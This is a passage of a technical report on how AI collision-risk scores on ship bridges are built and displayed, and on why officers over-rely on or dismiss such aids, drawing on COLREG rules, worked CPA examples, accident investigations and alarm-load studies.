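# Explaining AI risk scores to ship's officers: what to show, and how to prevent overreliance and dismissal

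## The officer of the watch and the AI risk score

The officer of the watch is the deck officer in charge of navigating a ship during a watch, on the master's behalf. Much of the work is noticing other ships early and keeping clear of them. Since the 1960s, officers have had radar that tracks other vessels and calculates how close they will come. Shipowners are now adding decision-support systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess the traffic or suggest a manoeuvre, while the officer decides and acts. These systems may give each vessel or situation a risk score, a number or colour that indicates how dangerous it is. They may also raise a flag, an alert that draws the officer's attention to a particular vessel or situation.

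Officers can rely on a risk score too much or too little. Overreliance is following an aid when it is wrong, or failing to check what it does not flag. Dismissal is ignoring, overriding or switching off an aid when it is right. Designers want calibrated reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many researchers hope to improve calibration by showing officers more of the system's working. Transparency means showing what the system has detected, what it has concluded and what it will do next. An explanation states why the system produced a particular score or piece of advice. For example, drawing a ferry's predicted track on the screen is transparency, while text saying that the ferry scored high because that track passes 0.3 miles ahead is an explanation.

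### How an officer judges an approaching ship

Officers must follow the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which apply to all vessels on the high seas. The US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains the text. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions.

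The oldest test for risk of collision needs only a compass. The officer takes the bearing of the approaching ship, waits, and takes it again. If the bearing hardly changes as the ship gets closer, the two ships are heading for the same spot, and Rule 7 requires the officer to treat this as a risk of collision. There can still be a risk when the bearing changes, particularly with a very large ship, with a tow or at close range. When in doubt, the officer must assume there is a risk. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information".

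Radar is one of three instruments that add to what the officer can see. It measures the range and bearing of anything that returns an echo, and a tracking function works out the object's course and speed from successive echoes. Under *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, a radar should show the trend of a target's motion within one minute and a prediction of that motion within three. Tracking accuracy can drop sharply while the officer's ship or the target is turning, and for a while afterwards.

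With the Automatic Identification System (AIS), ships broadcast their own identity, position, course and speed. This lets the officer call another ship by name on the radio, but only if that ship has a working transmitter, and the data are only as accurate as what it sends. The electronic chart display (ECDIS) shows depths, hazards and the planned route, so the officer can see whether there is room to turn.

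The officer then works out which ship must give way, and acts. Under Rule 8, the action should be positive and taken in ample time, and any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily. The officer should avoid a string of small alterations, and must keep checking until the other ship is past and clear.

### CPA and TCPA in one crossing

Radar and AIS displays boil an encounter down to a distance and a time. CPA, the closest point of approach, is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed. TCPA is the time until then. (Many research papers write DCPA for the distance.)

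In this example, the day is clear and both ships are power-driven. The officer's ship, called own ship, steers 000° (due north) at 12 knots. A target 6 nautical miles away, bearing 050°, steers 270° (due west), also at 12 knots.

1. Put own ship at the origin. The target is 6 × sin 50° = 4.596 miles to the east and 6 × cos 50° = 3.857 miles to the north.
2. Subtract own ship's motion from the target's. Seen from own ship, the target moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots, which makes 17 knots towards the south-west.
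3. The distance is smallest after (4.596 × 12 + 3.857 × 12) ÷ (12² + 12²) = 101.4 ÷ 288 = 0.352 hours. TCPA is about 21 minutes.
4. In that time the target moves 4.227 miles west and 4.227 miles south relative to own ship. It ends up 0.37 miles east and 0.37 miles south of it.
5. CPA is √(0.37² + 0.37²), or about 0.52 miles.

Own ship is heading north, so a target to the south-east is already behind its beam. About two minutes later the target crosses own ship's wake, 0.74 miles astern.

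The officer who relies on compass bearings sees this:

| Minutes from the start | Range (nautical miles) | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 050° |
| 6 | 4.3 | 052° |
| 12 | 2.6 | 056° |
| 18 | 1.0 | 076° |
| 21.1 | 0.52 | 135° |

In the first six minutes the bearing changes by two degrees. Few officers would call that appreciable, so a risk of collision exists under Rule 7 even though the calculated tracks never meet.

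Own ship must give way under Rule 15 because the vessels are crossing and the target is on its starboard side. The target must hold its course and speed. This is not overtaking, because own ship is 40° off the target's port bow, far from the sector astern that Rule 13 covers. "Passes astern" can sound reassuring, but it means that own ship will cross 0.74 miles ahead of the target, which Rule 15 says the give-way vessel should avoid if circumstances allow. The officer cannot tell any of this from the CPA figure alone. The COLREGs give no number for a safe distance, so the officer has to judge whether half a mile is enough, subject to the master's orders.

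The size of the turn matters too. If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once, it passes behind the target with a CPA of about 1.0 mile, and a 60° turn gives about 2.5 miles. A 10° turn brings the CPA to zero, because it removes the small lead that would have taken own ship across the target's bow. These figures ignore the time a ship needs to turn. Judging by them, a small error in a measured course can also make a large difference to the CPA. Some radars have a trial manoeuvre function that lets the officer try out such turns on the screen first.

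### What AI adds

Cameras are the most visible addition. Software finds objects in daylight and thermal images and classifies them as, say, a vessel, a buoy or a person in the water. In *SEA.AI and Anschütz to Fuse Machine Vision into Autonomics*, a company release published by The Maritime Executive in August 2026, the camera firm SEA.AI gives the example of a ferry crossing a crowded strait at night with an unlit fishing boat close to its track. Radar may not reliably track such a small boat, and the boat may not carry AIS. The two companies plan to feed the camera's detections into Anschütz's navigation suite, which would propose a course change for the officer to confirm. At the time of the release, the partnership's design and validation work was only starting.

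Ordinary radars without AI already combine a radar echo and an AIS report into one symbol when their position and motion agree. A camera adds another source to reconcile and gives the officer another reason to wonder which sensor detected the object when a symbol appears.

Systems that suggest manoeuvres mostly work by comparing options. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used planner that generates candidate tracks by adding course and speed changes to the autopilot's settings. It predicts where the other vessels will go and adds up seven penalties for each candidate. One is for the risk of collision with moving vessels, two concern compliance with the COLREGs and changes of behaviour during an encounter, and the other four are for departures from the planned and previous course and speed. The planner picks the track with the lowest total,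 then repeats the procedure about five seconds later. Its advice therefore reflects a trade-off between safety, rules and efficiency that somebody set in advance.

### From a CPA alarm to a learned score

A conventional alarm is easy to check. It sounds when a target's CPA and TCPA both fall below set limits, and according to the radar standard, the equipment should clearly indicate the cause. With limits of 1 mile and 20 minutes, the alarm in the crossing example sounds about a minute after the start, when TCPA drops below 20 minutes. With a CPA limit of 0.5 miles, it stays silent, and the officer can see that this is because the CPA is 0.52 miles. The limits may be badly set, but the officer can find that out from the screen.

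A risk score puts more into a single number. Researchers often use a collision risk index, and *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) gives a typical form, here in simplified notation:

CRI = a₁ √(u(CPA) × u(TCPA)) + a₂ u(bearing) + a₃ u(range) + a₄ u(relative speed)

Each u uses bounds to turn a measurement into a grade of danger between 0 and 1, and each a is a weight. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a CPA at or below a lower bound a grade of 1, and a CPA at or above an upper bound a grade of 0. It grades TCPA the same way.

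The risk score depends heavily on the bounds chosen for distance and time, as an example with invented bounds shows. Suppose the grade for distance falls in a straight line from 1 at 0.5 miles to 0 at 2 miles, and the grade for time from 1 at 10 minutes to 0 at 30. The crossing example then gets 0.98 for distance and 0.44 for time, and the square root of their product is 0.66. If the bounds are instead 0.25 and 1 mile, and 5 and 25 minutes, the same two ships in the same positions get 0.35. An officer who moved from one vessel to another could therefore see a lower score for the same traffic only because the software was set differently. The shape of the curve may also be chosen for reasons no officer would guess. The 2021 study used a steeper curve because, with a sensor range of only 1,500 metres, it improved the training of the software that steered the vessel.

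An officer with the formula, the bounds and a calculator could in principle check such an index, but could not check a learned score this way. *AIS-LLM* (2025) presents a model that estimates collision risk from AIS data, among other tasks. The researchers simulated encounters from AIS records of the Norwegian coast, calculated a "ground-truth" index for each one with established formulas, and trained the model to reproduce those values. Its reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with a formula, which itself depends on choices about bounds and weights. This procedure does not make a score of 0.7 a 70 percent chance of collision, though an officer could easily read it that way.

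Other systems keep the CPA but use machine learning to predict the tracks. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) predicts the paths of a vessel and its neighbours and flags any pair whose CPA falls below 500 metres. The researchers based that limit on the spacing of position reports in their data and the average length of a tanker. In their demonstration, the system flagged a pair with a CPA of 226 metres more than 100 minutes ahead. It would not have flagged the crossing example, where the CPA is about 970 metres. An officer who took the absence of a flag to mean no action was needed would have missed a duty to give way.

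The inputs can be estimates as well. *FURIOUS* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a display of collision risk for human navigators, built from Korean AIS data. The software estimates a vessel's length from its type and tonnage by interpolating between known ships. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but an estimated value can look just like a measured one on the screen unless the designer marks the difference.

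### Systems at sea in 2026

Decision-support systems for crewed ships are already sold commercially. One of the most widely sold is HiNAS Control, made by Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai. Avikus says it detects nearby vessels and obstacles, assesses the situation and manoeuvres to avoid collisions. DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that certifies ships and their equipment), has given it type approval, so owners can install it without further verification for each ship. The trade body IoT M2M Council's *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* puts cumulative orders at more than 500 and reports that HD Hyundai has fitted the system as standard since 2023. Neither the orders nor the type approval shows how many ships now use the system or whether it has prevented accidents.

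Avikus also developed a framework for verifying fuel savings from HiNAS Control, based on performance data from ships that carry the system. ABS, an American classification society, reviewed and certified the framework (ABS, 2025). The framework does not assess whether the system helps officers avoid collisions.

The evidence from users that these aids improve safety is thin. Orca AI, another maker, supplies a watchkeeping aid that the shipowner Seaspan expanded from small trials to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who was involved in that rollout and now runs ship management for CMA CGM's owned fleet, described immediate safety improvements in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* in September 2026. His account is that of a satisfied customer and includes no counts of collisions or near misses. It also concerns a particular use, in which his team ashore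 analysed how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure and gave captains feedback. This coaching may well have improved safety, but that does not show how an officer on watch responds to a risk score.

A few companies are going further. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that in June 2026 Avikus, Polaris Shipping, ABS and HD Hyundai began studying a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a large ore carrier in light ocean traffic. In May 2026, governments adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

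### Advising an officer, or supervising a ship that steers itself

Much of the research on transparency and explanation concerns these autonomous ships, including the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). In such studies, the person is often a supervisor. In the experiment by Jose and colleagues, the system proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor either approves it or takes control of the vessel. Four experienced mariners took part, using a simulated 8-metre boat whose system had the exact position of every other vessel.

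An officer aboard a conventional ship has a different job from a supervisor. The officer has been keeping a look-out, has a view from the window, and normally has a plan before any advice arrives. If the officer ignores the advice, the ship continues under that plan. A supervisor may only start following the situation after an alert, and then has to understand it before judging the proposal. A display that gives a supervisor necessary background may therefore only repeat what the officer already knows, and draw the officer's attention away from the window. Findings about which information helps people understand a system probably transfer between the two jobs better than findings about workload or timing.

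Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, study a situation closer to the officer's. They describe the present state at sea as decision support with people on board, the first of IMO's four levels of autonomy. Their online survey showed maritime professionals and students still images of close encounters, first without and then with the output of a "maritime assistant". Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. One respondent valued the assistant as "just an extra tool" for building situation awareness, while another feared that the officer "would stop thinking by himself". The assistant's advice was always correct, however, so the survey could record attitudes to overreliance but not whether anyone would follow a wrong score.

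A single product can also give the officer both jobs. HiNAS Control can assess the traffic and carry out an avoiding manoeuvre, so an officer may receive advice from it at one moment and supervise it the next. Anyone specifying or approving such a system needs to know which job the officer has in each mode, because an officer who does nothing rejects the system's advice when it is advising but may let the manoeuvre go ahead when it is in control.

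## Overreliance on bridge automation

Officers relied too much on automation long before AI reached the bridge. The accidents in this section involved satellite positioning, autopilots, radar and electronic charts, not AI risk scores. They are still relevant to anyone specifying a risk score, because it draws on the same receivers and sensors and can go wrong when they do.

### How overreliance arises

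Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue. For example, a ship's AIS sends an outdated speed, the risk score comes out low, and the officer holds course. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it, such as an unlit fishing boat that neither radar nor AIS has picked up. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the officer sees nothing on the screen to question.

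Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Automation complacency is checking an aid less and less because it keeps being right. Even a diligent officer can become complacent. Suppose an aid misjudges one encounter in a thousand, and an officer checks every encounter by compass bearing. On average, 999 of every thousand checks only confirm what the screen already showed. Skipping some of them frees time for other work and usually does no harm, but a skipped check may be the one that would have caught the aid's error. An officer with a more reliable aid has even less reason to check.

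In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board found this pattern on a ship whose officers had followed a wrong position for a day and a half. The report cites research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly and that a vivid display can bias their judgement. It also uses a term from aviation research, "primary/backup inversion", for when operators stop reading the main indicator and wait for the alarm that was only meant to back it up. Officers could likewise start waiting for flags on a traffic display instead of keeping a look-out.

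Automation can also weaken situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had 16 students steer a simulated coaster through a Danish fjord, by hand on one route and with an autopilot on another. The researchers froze the simulation at unpredictable moments and asked the students about the situation. With the autopilot on, the students knew less, especially about what came next, such as the distance to the next waypoint and the next change of course. They were also worse at saying how many vessels were nearby, although the display marked them in bright red. They were slightly better at naming structures on the shore, so they had not simply stopped looking out. None of the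 students was a mariner, and officers might lose less awareness than they did.

### What opacity adds

An aid is opaque when the officer cannot see what its output is based on. Opacity removes a chance to recover when the inputs fail, though it does not cause complacency by itself. The output may look just as it did before the failure. A score of 0.35 looks the same whether it was calculated from a fresh radar track or from an AIS report several minutes old.

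*An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers & Their Trust* (Chan, Pazouki and Norman) compared a fault that showed on the main instruments with one that did not. Fifty cadets and officers stood simulated watches on a bulk carrier steering due north. In one watch, the rudder moved 7.5° to starboard and stayed there. The turn indicator froze, but the radar correctly showed the ship turning. In another watch, the gyrocompass, which supplies the heading to other equipment, drifted by 3° a minute. The ship turned, but the heading display and radar still showed due north. Participants could notice the drift only from other evidence, such as the clicking of the magnetic compass, the movement of nearby ships or the second gyrocompass. An off-course alarm eventually sounded in both watches.

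| Participants who | Rudder fault | Gyrocompass drift |
|---|---|---|
| reacted before the alarm | 52% | 16% |
| reacted only after the alarm | 38% | 14% |
| never reacted | 10% | 70% |

Among people who had not reacted before the alarm sounded, 19 of 24 then responded to the rudder fault, but only 7 of 42 responded to the compass fault. People may find it easy to discount an alarm when the main instruments show nothing wrong. Experience helped only in part. All 14 qualified officers caught the rudder fault, but half of them missed the compass fault.

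The researchers suggest complacency or automation bias as possible reasons. However, the two watches differed in other ways. The rudder fault turned the ship faster, and there was more traffic during the drift, so the gap between 90 and 30 percent cannot be attributed to opacity alone.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, a loose antenna cable cut off the GPS receiver's satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. The next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

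The ship drifted seventeen miles over some 33 hours, or about half a knot, which was too slow for anyone to feel. The radar screen showed a map with the planned track, the buoys and the ship's position, and the map did not visibly change when the satellite data stopped. When the master looked at it on the last evening, it showed the ship within 200 metres of its track.

The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second and then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR", which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. Although they read coordinates from its screen every hour to plot the ship's position, all testified that they had not seen the letters. The receiver also marked its data as invalid in the signal it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot's manufacturer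 had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

The officers relied on another alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's dead-reckoning position were more than 200 metres apart. After the cable failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. Earlier GPS failures had set it off, and the officers probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working. The hourly plots falsely reassured them for a similar reason, because they were copying the receiver's own coordinates onto the chart.

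Several independent checks could have exposed the error:

| Check | What it could have revealed | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a positioning system using radio stations on land | The ship's true position | The second officer treated it as a spare, for use if the GPS failed |
| Depth alarm at its usual 3 metres | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | They left it at 0 metres, the setting for use in port |
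| Radar on the 12-mile range | Nantucket Island | The second officer used the 6-mile range |
| Identifying the buoys by eye | That the ship was outside the traffic lanes | The chief officer relied on a radar echo, and the second officer reported a buoy he had not seen |
| Reports from the lookouts | Lights on land, and discoloured water ahead | The second officer acknowledged them and took no action |

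The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

A wrong display can affect how an officer interprets other evidence, as it did with the buoys. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar echo where and when he expected, from the map, to see the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. The echo was probably from another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and he saw no need to because the displays showed the ship on track. Later, the second officer failed to find the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track"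 and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The same reasoning applies to a risk score. Two readings that agree offer little reassurance if both depend on the same sensor, so the officer needs to know when they share one.

### The Priscilla, 2018

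The cargo ship Priscilla ran aground on the Pentland Skerries, a group of islands off northern Scotland, early on 18 July 2018. According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel* (2019), an officer took over the watch at 02:00 and switched off the steering mode that kept the ship on its planned track. He set a separate autopilot to hold a compass heading, then sat down and watched music videos on his phone. The ship moved south of its track, and he did not monitor its progress for about two hours.

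At about 04:00, he noticed on the radar that the ship was off track. He saw two islands ahead and decided to pass between them. The radar showed the gap but not the shallow reef in it, because he had not turned on the chart overlay. He also did not consult the ECDIS, where the reef was charted. Nobody had set up the ECDIS's safety corridors or warning sector, and its depth alarm sounded only seconds before the ship struck the reef.

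In this case, the independent check was the chart. While a shore station was warning him by radio, the officer added the overlay, saw the reef and put the rudder hard over, but it was too late.

The radar was working properly, but radar does not show submerged rock, as an officer should know. The officer treated an empty patch of screen as safe water, which is an error of omission. An officer could misread a risk display in the same way, because an area without flags may be free of traffic or may contain a boat the sensors have missed.

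People also warned the officer. About 12 minutes before the grounding, the coastguard told him that the islands were two miles ahead. He said he would alter course, but the shore station saw no alteration. Eight minutes later, the second station told him that there was clear water to the south, and he asked whether he should turn to starboard, which was north. MAIB concluded that he was not aware enough of the situation to turn away from danger. Even a clear flag may be of little use to an officer who has lost track of the surroundings.

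### Fatigue, lone watches and training

Fatigue does not appear to explain the Royal Majesty grounding. The second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before the last one. Two lookouts were on duty with him. Training was a weakness, however. The owner had not bought the manufacturer's course, and the second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision. He had been standing watches on his own for less than three weeks.

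Opacity best explains why the fault went unnoticed on the first day, when the ship was in open sea and the map looked normal. It explains much less about the last two hours, when a buoy was missing and the lookouts were reporting lights not normally visible from the traffic lanes. An officer could have known something was wrong without understanding the GPS receiver. The NTSB's finding on probable cause lists overreliance, inadequate training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act.

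On the Priscilla, opacity played a small part. The officer was alone at night, may have dozed off, and had not switched on the watch alarm, which sounds if nobody resets it every 12 minutes. MAIB had fully investigated six earlier groundings of similar-sized cargo ships on passage in UK waters between 2008 and 2017. In five of them, the watch alarm was off and there was no additional lookout. These six were not a random sample, but they suggest a problem that better on-screen explanations would not solve. A second person on the Priscilla's bridge would probably have helped more than a better explanation.

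### When officers can see other ships' routes

Even accurate information can change how officers apply the rules. In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested a function that let ships share their planned routes. The officer's ECDIS showed the next seven waypoints of another ship's route. An optional layer predicted where the two ships would meet, using both routes and the speeds broadcast by AIS. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, had worried that officers would use the displayed routes instead of radar and a proper look-out to avoid collisions. The developers intended them for planning at longer range.

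Twenty-four experienced navigators sailed ships in simulators in Sweden and Britain. They worked three at a time through six half-hour scenarios in daylight, calm weather and good visibility. One set of navigators sailed each scenario with the shared routes, and a different set sailed it without them. The researchers counted a COLREG breach when a navigator took action against the rules while the other ship was within 3.5 miles and less than 12 minutes from its closest point of approach.

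| | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance when taking action (nautical miles) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Average CPA after the action (nautical miles) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| COLREG breaches, all scenarios | 2 | 11 |
| COLREG breaches, crossing scenarios only | 2 | 8 |

With the routes on screen, the navigators acted earlier and passed slightly farther apart, but they broke the rules more often. No ships collided.

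One possible reason is that the rules apply to the encounter as it stands, while a shared route encourages the officer to act on how the encounter is expected to develop. In the crossing example from the previous section, own ship heads north and must give way to a target heading west. Suppose the target's shared route shows it turning north in ten minutes. The two ships would then run parallel about 3.2 miles apart, so the officer might see no reason to give way. If the target does not turn, the officer discovers this at that distance, with 11 minutes left before the closest point of approach. The shared route is only a plan, and the line on the screen does not change if the other crew leaves the route without updating it.

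Of the 24 navigators, 17 considered the information trustworthy most of the time or always, but 14 rated the risk of overreliance as high or extremely high. Seventeen thought it likely that officers would shift from radar and visual checks towards the ECDIS when judging the risk of collision. In 48 of 71 responses given after individual runs, navigators reported having based a decision on the shared routes.

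Aylward and colleagues had too little data to test the breach count statistically, and because three navigators shared each scenario, one confused encounter could have produced more than one breach. They also counted as breaches some manoeuvres that the ships had agreed by radio, and did not analyse the radio traffic. The results suggest that shared routes can change how officers apply the rules, but they do not measure how often officers follow wrong information, because the study did not plant false routes.

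### From navigator to backup

Using reliable automation every day can also change what officers are able to do without it. In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed five navigators from two Norwegian ferries that could cross automatically, one of which could also dock itself. Neither system could avoid other vessels, so the navigators still had to watch the traffic and take over when necessary. One navigator said of the new job, "We are the backup if something happens."

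The crew of the ferry with automatic docking used the automation on 50 to 70 percent of trips and steered by hand at least twice a shift to keep in practice. The company's written procedures included manual practice. On the other ferry, nearly every crossing was automatic, and one navigator said he had stopped steering manually a year and a half earlier. These are the navigators' own accounts, and nobody tested their ship-handling. Even so, a navigator who is out of practice may hesitate to take over, or do it badly.

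Veitch and colleagues also interviewed nine designers and researchers, several of whom talked about getting the operator back "in the loop" quickly after an alert. One wanted to be able to document that a system gives ten seconds' warning and that operators are trained to respond in that time. The navigators described decisions that do not easily fit this sequence of alert and response. For instance, one took over from a system that was working normally in rough weather because he could steer a more comfortable course for the passengers. The skill that officers are most likely to lose when they get risk scores may be judging an encounter without them.

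Taking over is hard even when a system announces its plan. In a simulated Norwegian fjord, seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight encounters. Each time, the officer came to the bridge after an alert and had one to two minutes to study the system's plan on a chart before the ship carried it out. Some plans were dangerous or poor, and the chart did not show the reasons for the plans. The officers generally judged simple encounters well and complex ones less well. In one encounter, five of the seven took over although experts considered it unnecessary, and two of those interventions brought the ships dangerously close without the officers realising.

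Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly better at deciding when to take over. With only seven people, a modest link could easily have gone undetected, but the result is a reason not to approve a display just because officers say it makes sense to them. The officers also differed widely in how readily they stepped in, with one taking over in seven of the eight encounters and another in only two.

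## Dismissal of bridge aids, and whether opacity causes it

Officers can also dismiss an aid that is right, for at least three reasons. The aid may raise so many false alarms that officers stop checking them. It may give advice that contradicts their training, with no explanation. Or it may show them only what they can already see.

Opacity could contribute to all of these, since it makes a genuine alarm harder to tell from a false one, but they need different remedies. A stated reason might persuade an officer to consider an unexpected turn. An alarm that sounds every 15 seconds needs different settings, and explaining it will do little to help.

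Ignoring an alarm is not always a mistake. An officer who is already steering for a waypoint loses nothing by ignoring an alarm that announces it. But the habit could spread to alarms that the officer needs to act on.

### How many alarms officers hear

In *Investigations into Shipborne Alarm Management* (2007), Motz and Baldauf counted the alarms on two voyages. A container ship bound from Hamburg to Southampton had 205 in 29 hours, and a cruise ship bound from Majorca to Malta had 220 in 26 hours. The most alarms in one hour were 26 on the container ship, in the English Channel, and 40 on the cruise ship, as it left its first port.

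About half of the container ship's alarms and 60 percent of the cruise ship's appeared on the radar display. Most of these were collision or lost-target warnings triggered by AIS. The container ship's system calculated CPA and TCPA even for AIS targets that nobody had activated on the screen, so it produced many warnings in crowded waters such as harbour approaches.

The container ship's officers dealt with this by setting the CPA or TCPA limit to zero when they left Hamburg and while a pilot was on board in the Elbe. This stopped the unwanted collision warnings, but also any valid ones. On the cruise ship, the officer of the watch deleted targets from the display to reduce lost-target alarms.

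*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for the classification society Lloyd's Register, gives more recent counts. Observers on the bridges of two sister passenger ships recorded every alarm by hand. Both ships were less than three years old and complied with IMO's standard for managing bridge alerts. On overnight passages of about 160 miles between Spanish islands, one ship had 352 alarms and the other 105.

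| Average alarms per hour | Open sea | Coastal waters | Confined waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship (2007) | 4.9 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Cruise ship (2007) | 3.2 | 10.8 | 26.2 |
| First passenger ship (2024) | 14.7 | 26.1 | 41.6 |
| Second passenger ship (2024) | 4.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |

The sister ships had the same equipment but different settings. The first used the limits in its company's policy, while the captain of the second had ordered more relaxed ones. The second ship also met slightly less traffic and did not have to pass through a long, narrow port entrance, so the settings do not account for the whole difference.

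Lloyd's Register announced a 197 percent rise in open-sea alarms over nearly two decades in *Alarms on ships must be rationalised to support crew welfare*. That figure compares the average for the two passenger ships with a baseline of 3.2 alarms an hour. Schliemann-Haug attributes the baseline to three passenger ships, but it matches what Motz and Baldauf reported for their one cruise ship. The quieter of the two newer ships was close to that baseline. A handful of voyages cannot establish a trend, but they show that the alarm load depends heavily on where the ship is and how the alarm limits are set.

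Schliemann-Haug's most telling recording is a third one, made on the first ship during a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. In 2 hours and 41 minutes the observers counted 163 alarms, nearly all from the radar and ECDIS, with a peak of 74 an hour. The two officers on watch called it a quiet passage and guessed that there had been 50 to 70 alarms. They navigated mainly by looking out of the window, while one of the quartermasters posted as lookouts went round muting the alarms.

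The officers' choice was sensible, as Schliemann-Haug says. But they had in effect stopped using the alarm system, so they would probably have dismissed a correct warning along with the rest. The alarms also took up some of a lookout's time. And because the officers underestimated the number of alarms by more than half, a designer who relies on their estimates may be badly misled.

Schliemann-Haug also interviewed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships. Among the bridge officers, 61 percent said there were too many alarms, compared with 21 percent of the engineers. Still, 87 percent of the bridge officers rated the alarm system's support as "OK" or "very good" in ordinary conditions, and 55 percent did so for faults and demanding operations. Officers who could adjust their ECDIS settings tended to be happier with the number of alarms.

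The captain of a large cruise ship reported in a letter that 2,748 audible navigation alarms had sounded in 14 days, or 196 a day. During arrivals, an alarm for leaving the route corridor sounded every 10 to 15 seconds on all 12 displays, slightly out of sync, and the helmsman could not always hear the captain's orders. The captain had already cut the number of alarms as far as seemed safe, and feared that the team would miss an important one.

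Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm events from 11 vessels. Fewer than half of those vessels met a benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, and some crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. Much of this concerns engine rooms, so it is weaker evidence about the officer of the watch.

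### Why most flags can be false

None of these counts shows how many alarms were justified. For a risk flag, that depends on the aid's accuracy and also on how often danger occurs, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose that 1 encounter in 200 needs action the officer would not otherwise have taken. The aid flags 95 percent of these, and it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Over 20,000 encounters, the result is:

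| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action needed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No action needed | 1,990 | 17,910 | 19,900 |
| Total | 2,085 | 17,915 | 20,000 |

The aid misses very little, but only 95 of its 2,085 flags are genuine, so an officer who checks every flag finds nothing wrong about 21 times out of 22. Long runs of false flags are normal at this rate. If flags are independent of one another, the chance that the next 20 are all false is about 39 percent.

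Catching more of the dangerous encounters would barely raise the share of flags that are genuine. Even if the aid caught all 100, only 1 flag in 21 would be genuine. Reducing false flags would help far more. If the aid wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless encounters instead of 10 percent, about 1 flag in 3 would be genuine. For half of all flags to be genuine, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless encounter in 210.

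The share of flags that are correct also depends on the traffic. In waters where 1 encounter in 20 needs action, about 1 in 3 of the original aid's flags would be correct. An officer could find the same product useful in a busy strait and a nuisance in the open ocean. A supplier who quotes only the 95 percent therefore tells the buyer very little about what officers will experience. The buyer also needs the false-flag rate and the kind of traffic in which the supplier measured it.

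These numbers are invented, and real flags are harder to sort into genuine and unnecessary. In the crossing example, the ships would pass half a mile apart if neither acted, and officers might disagree about whether a flag there was necessary. A flag can also be accurate but useless because the officer is already turning the ship when it appears.

Such accurate but useless alarms are common on the bridge. Schliemann-Haug's first passenger ship received many ECDIS alerts for approaching a waypoint or crossing a charted area. Officers on several ships generally ignored the alerts about crossing areas. When asked what value these alerts had, one experienced chief mate replied, "Honestly… it brings none."

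### What 19 navigators did with a manoeuvre adviser

Alarms only call for attention, but when an aid recommends a turn, officers can also dismiss it because they disagree. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, using Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), which the Finnish marine equipment maker Wärtsilä had not yet put on sale.

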